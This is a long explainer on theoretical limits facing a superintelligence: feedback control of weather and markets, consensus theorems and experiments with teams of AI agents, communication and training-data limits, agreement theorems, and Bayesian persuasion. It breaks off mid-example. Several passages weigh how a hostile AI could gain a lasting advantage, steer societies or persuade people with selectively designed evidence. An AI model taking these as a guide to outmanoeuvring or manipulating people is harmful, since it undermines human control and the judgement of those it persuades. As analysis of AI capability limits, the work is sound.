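ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

where ΔH is the largest reduction in the system's entropy and I is the information that the controller has gathered about its state. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

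Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be in either position. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can always make sure the switch ends up off. But if the controller has a reset button that turns the switch off from either position, it doesn't need to look.

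The reset button is an important exception because it lets force or good design replace information. For example, shaking a pendulum's pivot fast enough holds the pendulum upright without any sensor. Where every available action leaves the system chaotic, as in the method of Ott and colleagues, the controller must measure. To keep a pinball within a range of one centimetre, it would have to locate the ball to within about two millimetres. Predicting 20 bounces takes a much more precise measurement, to within far less than the width of an atom. But the controller must measure and push the ball at every bounce for as long as control lasts.

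### Steering the weather

Feedback makes von Neumann's plan more plausible than Dyson allowed. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested feedback on Lorenz's three-variable model of moving air, which switches chaotically between two patterns. They kept the model in one pattern using imperfect measurements and small pushes.

The real atmosphere has far more variables, so waiting for it to come close to a chosen state would take too long. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that the weather over the Northern Hemisphere would take about 10^30 years to repeat itself to within the measurement errors of the time. A weather controller would therefore have to push the atmosphere towards its target from whatever state it was in.

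Measuring the atmosphere in enough detail would be harder than sending the controller enough bits. If the atmosphere had a million independent patterns of error and each doubled once a day, the data-rate theorem would require only about 12 bits a second. But small eddies change within minutes, and tracking them would require sensors almost everywhere. The controller would also need some way to act on all the unstable patterns. The Caltech notes show that a single control can be enough to stabilize several unstable directions if it affects all of them, but no single device affects the weather over a whole continent.

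A typical hurricane releases heat at well over 100 times the rate at which the world generates electricity, so a controller could not overpower one. The controller would have to find places where a small push has a large effect, which would require good forecasts for at least the next few days.

It is also hard to learn from attempts, because the system might have changed anyway. From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. Hurricane Debbie's winds fell by about 30% after one seeding in 1969, but researchers later found that unseeded hurricanes often go through similar changes. Weather modification has worked better on a small scale. In Idaho in 2017, radar showed snow forming along the path of a seeding aircraft. A superintelligence could probably find better places to intervene than people can, but it would still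 need aircraft and sensors.

### Markets and politics

Central banks steer economies even though nobody can say what an economy will look like in ten years. In the two decades before 2021, many central banks kept inflation close to 2% on average by reviewing interest rates every few weeks. They still needed some foresight, because a change in rates can take a year or more to have its full effect. Their control was imperfect, and US inflation passed 9% in 2022.

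Touchette and Lloyd's limit applies to societies as well as to ribbons, because the proof requires only a controller and a system with a range of possible states. A superintelligence that wanted to keep a share price or a party's support within a narrow range would have to gather information about it or use a method that works without information. A law that fixes the price of bread is one such method. It makes the price certain without information about supply and demand, though it may cause shortages.

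It is much less clear whether the method of Ott and colleagues applies to societies. Nobody has shown that economies or electorates have unstable orbits that small corrections could stabilize. The method also relies on the system returning to similar states and responding in the same way each time. The ribbon completed a cycle about every second, but a country may hold a national election every few years, and the parties, voters and issues change in between. People can also work out what a controller is doing and act against it, as currency traders did in 1992 when they forced Britain to abandon its exchange-rate target. Calculating the data rate needed to control a society also requires knowing how fast errors grow in it.

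Feedback weakens Barak and Edelman's case against the AI chief executive. An AI that could correct its course every day might not need a ten-year plan that nobody can check. But feedback divides a long task into many short ones, and Barak and Edelman expect people with AI tools to keep up on short tasks. To gain a lasting advantage, a hostile AI would need better sensors, more ways to act or faster reactions than its opponents. Intelligence helps with all of these, but so do money, legal authority and an existing network of staff and equipment.

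A retailer could test whether frequent feedback matters more than better planning. In some shops, a strong AI would set prices once a quarter. In others, a weaker AI would set them every day using the latest sales. If the weaker AI earned more, feedback would have mattered more, at least for prices.

The harder question for a company is which course to hold. An engineer can try several orbits of a ribbon and keep the best one, but a company that holds its market share at 30% can't easily find out whether 20% and higher profits would have left it better off in ten years. It may therefore still need a long forecast to choose its target.

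## Does consensus impossibility limit many copies of one AI?

A superintelligence that ran a company would probably work as many copies at once, and the copies would sometimes have to agree on one plan. Theorists proved in the 1980s that agreement can be impossible to guarantee, even among identical machines. In 2026 a blogger argued that these theorems will limit teams of AI agents no matter how intelligent the agents become.

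### The FLP theorem

Fischer and colleagues consider two or more computers, which they call processes. Each starts with a 0 or a 1 and follows a fixed program that makes no random choices. Messages always arrive intact and exactly once, but they can take any length of time and arrive out of order. The processes have no synchronised clocks. At most one of them may stop without warning, and the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is just slow.

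A consensus protocol must satisfy three conditions: no two processes decide on different values, both 0 and 1 are possible results (perhaps from different starting values), and some process eventually decides in every run. The FLP theorem states that no protocol satisfies all three.

The proof supposes that some protocol does. Call a state "open" if the protocol could still end in either 0 or 1.

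1. **Some starting state is open.** Suppose instead that the starting values always fix the result. We can get from any set of starting values to any other by changing one value at a time, so somewhere a single change must flip the result. With three processes, for example, 001 might lead to 0 and 011 to 1. But if the middle process crashes before it does anything, the other two can't tell these cases apart and must decide the same way in both.
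2. **The scheduler can deliver any waiting message and keep the state open.** It may have to deliver some other messages first. Suppose this fails for a message m. Then at some point, delivering m at once fixes the result at 0, but delivering another message, m′, just before it fixes the result at 1. If m and m′ go to different processes, their order makes no difference to the state they lead to, so the result can't differ. If they go to the same process, let that process pause. The others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. When it wakes up, the order of its messages could still lead to either result, although the others have already decided.
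3. **Repeat for ever.** The scheduler serves each process in turn, starting with its oldest message, and keeps the state open every time. Every message arrives, but nobody ever decides.

No process crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the protocol must always be ready to continue without any one process. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works if a majority of the processes are running at the start and none of them stops later.

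### Ways round it

The scheduler in the proof knows the protocol and picks the worst possible delivery order for ever, which no ordinary network does. Fischer and colleagues say themselves that their theorem doesn't show that consensus can't be "solved" in practice. Borrill (2026), in *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet*, lists the main ways round it:

| Way round | What it gives up | When it finishes |
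|---|---|---|
| Randomised protocols (Ben-Or, 1983) | Fixed programs, and certainty of finishing | With probability 1 |
| Partial synchrony (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) | Unlimited delays | Once messages arrive within some time limit, even an unknown one |
| Failure detectors (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) | The inability to tell a crashed process from a slow one | If most processes survive and the detector eventually stops suspecting some working process |

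In Michael Ben-Or's protocol, processes that see no clear majority flip coins, and the scheduler can't make the coins differ forever. If five processes all flip, their coins match one time in 16, so the chance that they never match in 100 rounds is about 0.16%.

Borrill, who works for a network company, argues that engineers chose to allow unlimited delay when they designed their networks. A cable between two machines has a known length and speed, so a suitable protocol could treat silence as proof that nothing was sent. That would help copies in one data centre more than copies scattered around the world.

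### How Paxos and Raft work

Most practical systems use Paxos, Raft or a closely related protocol. These protocols never allow conflicting decisions, and they make progress whenever the network works reasonably well.

Suppose five copies use Raft. One of them is the leader, and it counts plan A as decided once three copies, including itself, have stored it. If the leader then goes silent, another copy's timer runs out and it stands for election, for which it needs three votes. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so at least one voter has stored plan A. Raft forbids a copy to vote for a candidate whose records are less up to date than its own. The new leader must therefore already have plan A. (Paxos lets a copy with older records lead, but makes it ask a majority first and continue with the latest plan it hears about.)

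A timer that runs out too early triggers an unnecessary election, which wastes time but can't produce a second decision. The FLP theorem still applies, because elections could in principle keep interrupting one another forever. Raft makes this unlikely by having each copy wait a random time before it starts an election.

Google's worldwide database, Spanner, uses Paxos. Kubernetes manages much of the world's cloud software and usually keeps its records in a system that uses Raft. Eric Brewer of Google reported in 2017 that Spanner was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. FLP rules out only consensus algorithms that are certain to finish, so *The Computer System Trail* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from FLP that "no consensus algorithm really exists!"

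### When the network splits

Under the CAP theorem, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, no shared data store can guarantee both consistency and availability if its network can lose messages. Consistency means that the store behaves as if there were only one copy of the data, so everyone sees the latest change. Availability means that every request to a working machine gets an answer. The P refers to partitions, which are breaks that cut some machines off from others.

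Suppose one copy of an AI in Paris and another in Tokyo share a budget with $100 left, and the link between them fails. A supplier in each city then asks for $100. However intelligent the copies are, neither can know what the other has just done. If both answer without waiting, they must either refuse a payment the budget could cover or risk spending the same $100 twice.

The copies can prepare for this by agreeing in advance that each may spend $50 without asking. They lose some flexibility, but both can keep working. An army faces the same choice when a unit loses its radio, so the theorem doesn't put AI at a disadvantage to people. An opponent still has a reason to cut cables and jam signals, because a group that can't communicate must accept either delay or conflicting actions.

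### When some copies lie

A hacked copy might lie to the others, whereas a crashed one only goes silent. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) describe a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, where any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the one he sent. The paper proves that this is impossible with fewer than 3f + 1 generals when f of them are traitors, even if every message arrives promptly and the recipient knows who sent it.

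Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports that the order was to retreat. If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may be the liar and may have told lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 retreats when the commander is the liar, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently and break the rule.

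With a fourth general, the lieutenants can compare what they heard and follow the majority. The loyal generals must outnumber the traitors by more than two to one, even if they only need approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another.

Signatures make agreement easier. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, two contradictory signed orders expose him, and the lieutenants can both retreat by default. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signed messages, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. If messages can also be delayed for an unknown time, the 3f + 1 bound applies again. Copies of an AI could easily sign their messages, although digital signatures depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve.

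### The argument about coding agents

kirancodes.me's *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* applies these theorems to AI. The blogger, a verification researcher, was tired of hearing that the best way to solve coordination problems between AI agents was to wait a few months for better models.

The argument starts from a request such as "an app to track recipes", which many different programs would satisfy. If several agents each write a part, all the parts must fit the same program. When the agent that handles network connections picks a library, for example, the others have to work with that choice. The blogger concludes that building software together is a consensus problem.

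The FLP theorem would then apply. An agent reads its messages only when it finishes its current task, so there is no limit on delays, and it can "crash" by starting a command that never ends. However intelligent the agents are, they can't guarantee both that their software will be correct and that they will eventually agree on it. The blogger often sees agents undo each other's design decisions in a loop. In the post's argument, agents that misread the request also count as traitors, so consensus is impossible if a third or more of them misread it.

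Some of the post's statements of the theorems are slightly wrong. It says that FLP rules out consensus "in bounded time", but unlimited delays would make that impossible even if nothing could crash. Fischer and colleagues proved the much stronger result that the processes may never decide at all. The post also gives the Byzantine condition as n > 3f + 1, which would require five generals for one traitor when four are enough, though its next sentence uses the correct limit. Its most important omission is that signatures remove the "hard" limit on traitors in the setting it describes.

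### Is building software a consensus problem?

FLP requires that both 0 and 1 be possible results, which excludes the trivial protocol that always picks 0. A software team has no such requirement, because any program that satisfies the request will do under the blogger's own definition. The agents can therefore follow a rule fixed in advance, such as always using the most popular library.

If copies of one AI all receive the same request and choose in the same way, drawing any random choices from a shared list, they will arrive at the same design without exchanging messages. Human programmers can't do this nearly as well.

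This stops working when the copies learn different things. One may discover that the popular library has a bug after another has already built on it. They then start from different information and need a common decision, much as in FLP. So some software decisions are consensus problems, but far fewer than the post suggests, and near-identical copies should face fewer still.

### Does a misreading agent count as a traitor?

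A traitor in the Byzantine generals theorem tells different generals different things. The proof for three generals depends on this, because a loyal lieutenant can't tell which of the other two is lying. But an agent that has misread a request usually shows everyone the same mistake. If all the agents post their work where every agent can see it, they can agree by vote as long as a simple majority of them are sound.

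The blogger admits that the comparison is conservative and that voting is of little use when there are so many possible programs. A different danger for copies of one AI is that they are likely to misread an ambiguous request in the same way, then agree easily and build the wrong thing. Neither consensus theorems nor consensus protocols rule out this failure.

### Leaders, timeouts and tests

The obvious reply to the blogger is to put one agent in charge. The blogger answers that some work is lost when two agents' changes conflict, but losing work doesn't make the task impossible. A stronger objection is that the leader may crash, and choosing a new one is itself a consensus problem. The Raft consensus algorithm handles this with timeouts, and the software that runs the agents can also interrupt one that has stopped responding. The blogger accepts much of this and suggests giving agents a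 tool to check whether the others are still running, as a simple failure detector.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the value of central assignment. Teams of up to five agents worked on coding projects with 20 parts each. In some runs the researchers assigned the parts beforehand, and in others the agents divided them up themselves:

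| Median result | Parts assigned beforehand | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Self-organised teams were typically slower than a single agent. They overwrote each other's files and started parts before the work they depended on was ready. Fixed assignments avoided these problems but left teams waiting for slow members. The experiment favours central control, because the researchers knew in advance which parts depended on which, and a real leader would have to find out.

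Even perfect coordination has a ceiling. If a share p of the work can be split among s agents and the rest must happen in order, Amdahl's law limits the gain in speed to

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a task has to be done in order, a million copies can't do it twice as fast as one. This limit applies even without crashes, lies or delays, and it may constrain a large group of copies more than FLP does.

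*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent doing both jobs. Messages between the agents reduced clashes in the code but didn't raise the success rate. The agents broke promises, ignored questions and misjudged what their partners were doing.

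In a follow-up that May, CooperBench (2026) reported that a lead agent turned most of the conflicts into successes. The lead was also a single point of failure, and 87% of the remaining failures came from partial or broken attempts to combine the work.

Some clashes between copies are easy to prevent. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes watching two copies of Claude Code each create a database change numbered 267, with the second change silently overwriting the first. A shared counter that gives out each number only once would have prevented this. The task list in CooperBench's team mode works similarly, with each agent claiming a task in one uninterruptible step.

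If a program automatically tests the work at each stage and rejects whatever fails, an agent that misunderstood the request has to try again instead of misleading the others. As the blogger points out, this turns a traitor into something more like a crashed process, which is much easier to tolerate. This works only for mistakes that the tests detect.

### Experiments on agreement

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, removed the software and asked language models only to agree on a number. They gave each of 4, 8 or 16 agents a random starting number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number, saw everyone else's and voted on whether to stop. The agents had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers, and no agent had a reason to prefer any of them.

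With no traitors among the agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 75.4% of the time when its instructions didn't mention traitors and 59.1% when they warned that there might be some. Adding real traitors made agreement even rarer, mostly by causing the agents to run out of time and seldom by leading them to a wrong number.

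No impossibility theorem explains why the agents failed when none of them was a traitor. Messages arrived on time and nothing crashed, so the agents could have finished in one round by all picking the lowest starting number, which a program of a few lines would do correctly every time.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a growing number of traitors, all based on the small model Llama-3.2-3B. In theory the honest agents could tolerate up to seven traitors, but they often failed with two. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that hides the B highest and B lowest proposals from each honest agent, where B is the number of traitors. The remaining proposals all lie within the range of the honest ones, so traitors can no longer pull the group towards an extreme. Agreement rose to about 100%.

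The filter kept working with more than seven traitors. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that some strategy can defeat the honest agents, because these traitors used a crude one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the same family of filters to general answers and has the receiver judge each answer's reliability, so that a traitor can't rate its own.

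Better models also agree more often. In Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), *AGENTSNET*, groups of 4 to 16 agents had to settle on 0 or 1 by talking only to their neighbours in a network:

| Experiment | Model | Traitors | Runs that reached agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschla and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | None | 67% |
| Grötschla and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 100% |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | None | 16% |
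| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | None | 67% |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama-3.2-3B | 4 of 19 | 30% |
| Anand and Pappas, with filter | Llama-3.2-3B | 4 of 19 | 100% |

Large networks were still a problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, solved 85% of the small networks but almost none with 100 agents. All of these models are well behind the best available in December 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

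Another difficulty is that agents that reason about a question change their minds. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of three agents whose answers go from 17, 17 and 13 to 13, 17 and 13 after they read each other's work. The majority switched from 17 to 13, so stopping a round earlier would have locked in the wrong answer. Their protocol has a leader, as Raft does, and can wait until enough agents have agreed for two rounds in a row. It cut the average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20, with accuracy within 2.5% of other methods.

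The proof that answers never get worse assumes that an agent shown several solutions will always produce one at least as good as the best of them. The paper's own data don't fully support this assumption. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a weak model's score rose from 3% to 54% after it saw a stronger model's work, but the stronger model had scored 70%.

### Telling a weak model from a real limit

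If an ordinary program can succeed under the same conditions as the agents, no theorem made their task impossible. By this test, all the failures that occurred without traitors in these games were due to the models' limitations. Giving agents Raft as a tool and requiring them to follow what it records should prevent most of these failures, even if the agents never become good at negotiating.

Researchers would have to recreate a theorem's conditions to observe a real limit. For FLP, they could give the agents a fixed protocol with no clocks or coin flips, and let a program that knows the protocol choose the order of the messages. A smarter model following the same protocol would stall just as badly, but one allowed to flip coins would almost certainly finish.

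The case of three generals allows a sharper test because the theorem's argument also gives a limit on how often they can succeed. The argument uses three situations. In the first, the commander is loyal and orders an attack while lieutenant 2 lies. In the second, the commander is loyal and orders a retreat while lieutenant 1 lies. In the third, the commander lies to both. If the liars play well, lieutenant 1 can't tell the third situation from the first, and lieutenant 2 can't tell it from the second. Lieutenants who obey the loyal commander in the first two will therefore disagree in the third. The three chances of failure must then add up to at least 100%, so at least one must be a third or more. Without signatures, no three agents can be sure of succeeding more than two-thirds of the time against the best liar. If better models improved up to that level and then stopped, and signatures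 took them past it, the theorem's limit would explain why they had stopped.

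## How many bits must be exchanged?

Copies of an AI that never crash or lie may still have to exchange a lot of data before they can act together. Communication complexity is the number of bits that parties holding different inputs must exchange to compute a joint answer. Andrew Yao introduced the standard model in 1979. Alice and Bob each hold n bits that the other can't see, and they want to compute something that depends on both inputs. They can calculate as much as they like, and the model counts only the bits they send. Lower bounds in this model therefore hold however clever Alice and Bob are, and don't depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

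### Comparing two files

Suppose data centres in Paris and Tokyo each store a billion-bit file, and we want to know whether the files are identical. If we must be certain, we can't do much better than send one whole file from one centre to the other.

To see why, suppose some protocol always uses fewer than n bits. It then has fewer possible conversations than there are possible files. So there must be two different files, F and G, that produce the same conversation when both sides hold F as when both sides hold G. Now give F to Paris and G to Tokyo. Each side sees the messages it would see if the other held the same file, so both wrongly conclude that their files match.

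This proof assumes that neither side makes random choices. With randomness and a tiny risk of error, about 120 bits are enough. The two sides agree on a prime number p just above 10^18. Paris treats the bits of its file as the coefficients of a polynomial, a₀ + a₁r + a₂r² + …, and picks a random r below p. It divides the polynomial's value by p and sends r and the remainder to Tokyo. Tokyo does the same calculation on its own file, using the same r, and compares the remainders. Two different polynomials of this length give the same remainder for fewer than a billion values of r, so the chance of missing a difference is less than one in a billion. In general, the message needs on the order of log n bits.

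Paris must choose r after both files are fixed. An attacker who knew r in advance could make a different file that passes the test.

### Finding a free slot

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a calendar with n slots and want to know whether any slot is free for both. This is the set disjointness problem. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved in 1987 that solving it requires exchanging a number of bits proportional to n, even if Alice and Bob use randomness and accept a small chance of error.

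A later proof by Ziv Bar-Yossef and colleagues treats the problem as n small questions, one for each slot. In the hardest cases, at most one slot is free for both parties, and neither knows which one. Their messages must therefore carry some information about nearly every slot. No short summary of a calendar reliably reveals one shared free slot, whereas a short summary is enough to compare two files because a single changed bit almost always changes the remainder.

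The parties can exchange far fewer bits if the calendars are easier than this. If 1% of all slots suit both, Alice can report whether she is free in each of 460 randomly chosen slots, and Bob will find a match 99% of the time. With a quantum link, the parties need only a constant multiple of √n quantum bits, even for the hardest calendars.

Even the full exchange takes machines little time, since a link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send a billion bits in a hundredth of a second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that human speech carries about 39 bits a second, so two people would have to talk for about ten months without a break to exchange as much. Lower bounds of this size therefore limit people much more than they would limit copies of an AI.

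### Moving data inside a computer

Bits must also move within a single machine. The fast memory next to a processor is small, so the processor keeps fetching numbers from a larger, slower memory. In 1981 Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung used a game to prove a lower bound on this traffic. *Spectral Lower Bounds on the I/O Complexity of Computation Graphs* (2019) describes the game. Blue pebbles mark numbers in slow memory and red pebbles mark numbers in fast memory. The player has only S red pebbles, and the score is the number of transfers between the two memories.

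The usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables takes n³ multiplications. Hong and Kung showed that it must also move on the order of n³/√S numbers. A later argument uses geometry:

1. Divide the work into phases that each move S numbers. During a phase, the processor can use at most 2S entries of each table: the S that fast memory can hold at the start and the S that it moves.
2. Picture each multiplication as a small cube inside an n-by-n-by-n block. The three table entries it involves are its shadows on three walls of the block.
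3. By a theorem of Loomis and Whitney, a solid whose shadows have areas a, b and c has a volume of at most √(abc). Each phase can therefore do at most (2S)^(3/2) multiplications.
4. The whole job needs at least n³/(2S)^(3/2) phases, so it moves at least about n³/(2√2 · √S) numbers.

*Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) cites a stronger version, 2n³/√S − 2S. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns and a fast memory that holds a million numbers, the minimum is about two billion transfers, compared with a trillion multiplications. Four times as much fast memory would halve this minimum. The bound covers only the usual method, and Strassen's faster method has its own, smaller bound. An AI could therefore reduce the traffic with a better algorithm or better chips, but it could not go below the minimum for the algorithm and chips it chose.

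### Distance and the speed of light

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a message from Paris to Tokyo takes at least 49 milliseconds. Even in a vacuum, it would take 32 milliseconds. No protocol can get round this physical limit, but a good one can reduce the number of times the computers must wait for each other's messages. A conversation of 1,000 alternating messages would take at least 49 seconds, while one long message takes little more than 49 milliseconds if the link is fast enough.

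Training a large AI demands a lot of communication because its chips must keep combining their results. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Each building works on different data, and the parts of the calculation that need the fastest links stay close together. Only 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings, and much of it travels while the chips do other work.

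Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated the largest training run that could finish in three months. A model's layers must work in order, and so must successive updates to the model. They assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the communication between chips. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each update needs two multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. With 100 layers, that takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
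2. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. If each update uses four million tokens, the model can train on about 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
4. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 4.3 × 10^14 parameters and a training run of about 2 × 10^31 operations.

More chips would not raise this limit. In their simulations, chips begin to waste a lot of time once a training run reaches about 2 × 10^28 operations, over a hundred times the largest run at the time. But both figures depend on current training methods. Doubling the number of tokens per update would quadruple the limit, if the model still learned as much from each token. Under their most optimistic assumptions, the limit rises to 3 × 10^36 operations, but a run that large would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

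Researchers have since found ways to communicate less. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) drops the requirement that all chips hold the same version of the model. Groups of chips train separately, and a central program merges one piece of the model at a time without waiting for slow groups. The chips keep working during the transfers. Conventional training has to combine the groups' results at every step, so if the groups instead merge each piece once every 20 steps, total traffic falls about twentyfold.

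The new method also copes better with failures. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40% with all the chips in one group to 86% with 16 groups. Models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, although the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

Distance alone therefore seems unlikely to stop very large training runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run could use 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre. Home internet connections are much slower. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending a trillion 16-bit numbers once takes three days. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI still considers training over the internet technically feasible at the largest scale, but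 doubts that developers using this method will gather enough computing power this decade.

### How long it takes to agree

Communication might also limit how well people and AI can understand each other. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest, perfectly rational people can't "agree to disagree" if they share a prior, meaning they assigned the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Their estimates must be equal once they are common knowledge. The theorem doesn't put a limit on how long they have to talk first. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that reaching agreement doesn't take absurdly long, although he had started from the conjecture that it might.

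In the simplest version, Alice and Bob take turns to announce their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a war. With probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates will be within ε of each other after at most

1/(δε²) messages.

They need at most 1,000 messages to have a 90% chance of agreeing within ten percentage points, whether each knows a hundred facts or a trillion. Two-bit messages ("high", "medium" or "low") also work, though the constant factor in the bound is larger.

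The proof tracks the average square of the estimates. If Alice's estimate is 0.5 and a message will move it to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, her average estimate stays at 0.5 but the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.26. As long as the parties have at least a δ chance of disagreeing by more than ε, each message raises the average square by at least δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

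The assumptions are demanding. Both parties must be honest and share a prior, and each must know how the other's evidence would affect what the other says. The success probability is also calculated from that prior, which could be wrong. Aaronson's method for parties with limited computing power is impractical because its running time, though it doesn't grow with their knowledge, is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the assumption of perfect rationality with conditions that ordinary learning algorithms can meet.

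Agreement is also much easier than finding the right answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a different coin and want to know whether the coins match. Both start with an estimate of 50%, so they agree at once, though together they have enough information to be certain. Aaronson notes that for a typical function of two n-bit inputs, getting even roughly the right answer takes on the order of n bits. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that parties who try to reach agreement by repeatedly announcing which action they expect to be best may exchange arbitrarily many bits on a task that needs only a few.

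### Agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extended Aaronson's approach to groups with many objectives and no shared prior. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. For each task, every agent estimates a score between 0 and 1, such as how harmful an action is. The agents must probably agree within ε on every task. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, states that in some cases every protocol needs at least on the order of

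M N² log(1/ε) bits.

A stronger bound, M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), applies if the agents first build a common prior in a particular way and no single bit can change the odds by more than a fixed factor. D is the number of possible world states per task, and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, even for agents with unlimited computing power.

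The general bound isn't very large for realistic numbers of values. If the hidden constant is one, the bound for 1,000 tasks, 100 agents and a tolerance of 1% is about 66 million bits, roughly the size of a few photographs. If the agents were people, each could say their share aloud in under five hours.

Some tasks require communication that grows more slowly than N². Suppose each agent holds a private number and they all need to agree on the total. One coordinator could collect the numbers and send back the total in about 2N messages, so the communication would grow roughly in proportion to N. Nayebi's summary, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, treats the number of values as a more fundamental problem than the number of agents, partly because AIs often need to agree only with people, not with one another.

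The number of states is a more serious obstacle. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, D is 2^100, and nobody could discuss every case. But the bound concerns the worst case, and people's judgements about different situations usually have much in common. Someone who objects to theft doesn't have to discuss every object that could be stolen. Relying on general judgements like this makes rare exceptions harder to find. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and testing the most dangerous situations thoroughly.

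A commenter on Nayebi's summary suggested that needing many bits is less of a problem if an AI learns most of what people value from its training text. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter agreed but added that developers already train models on about 10^15 bits of text, so some bits are much easier to obtain than others. If that text reveals enough about what people value, people may have already sent most of the necessary bits. That would make the bound much less of an obstacle, but it wouldn't ensure that an AI draws the right conclusions from the text or cares about them.

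### When sending less is enough

A superintelligence could avoid most of the communication involved in comparing files, training across distant sites and reaching rough agreement by accepting a tiny risk of error, letting its copies work separately for longer, or sending summaries. It could not avoid the communication needed for disjointness, the problem of checking whether two sets share any item, when the shared item could be anywhere among billions, such as a single account that appears in two banks' records. Such a search is still practical on fast links, but it becomes slow if an opponent cuts the cables and leaves only a weak radio signal.

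Delay matters most when distant copies must react together. Copies on opposite sides of the Earth need at least about 130 milliseconds to exchange a question and an answer, unless the signal goes through the planet. Between Earth and Mars, the exchange takes at least six minutes. An AI that needs to respond faster must let each copy act alone, which carries the same risk of conflicting actions as a break in the network.

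Researchers could measure how far intelligence can replace communication by splitting a task among several copies of an AI and repeatedly cutting the number of bits they may exchange. If stronger models still succeeded with far fewer bits, most of the earlier communication would have been unnecessary. If every model failed at about the same number of bits, the researchers would have reason to look for a lower bound like the one for disjointness.

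## What limits persuasion?

Two honest people with the same prior can reach rough agreement fairly quickly, but a persuader wants one particular answer whether or not it is true. The theorem that comes closest to limiting such a persuader is from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies how far someone can influence a perfectly rational listener by choosing what evidence she sees.

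### The prosecutor and the judge

"Bayesian Persuasion," by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the full results, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

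If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge never convicts. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He can get more convictions with a flawed investigation. Out of 100 defendants, suppose it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the defendants it points to are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

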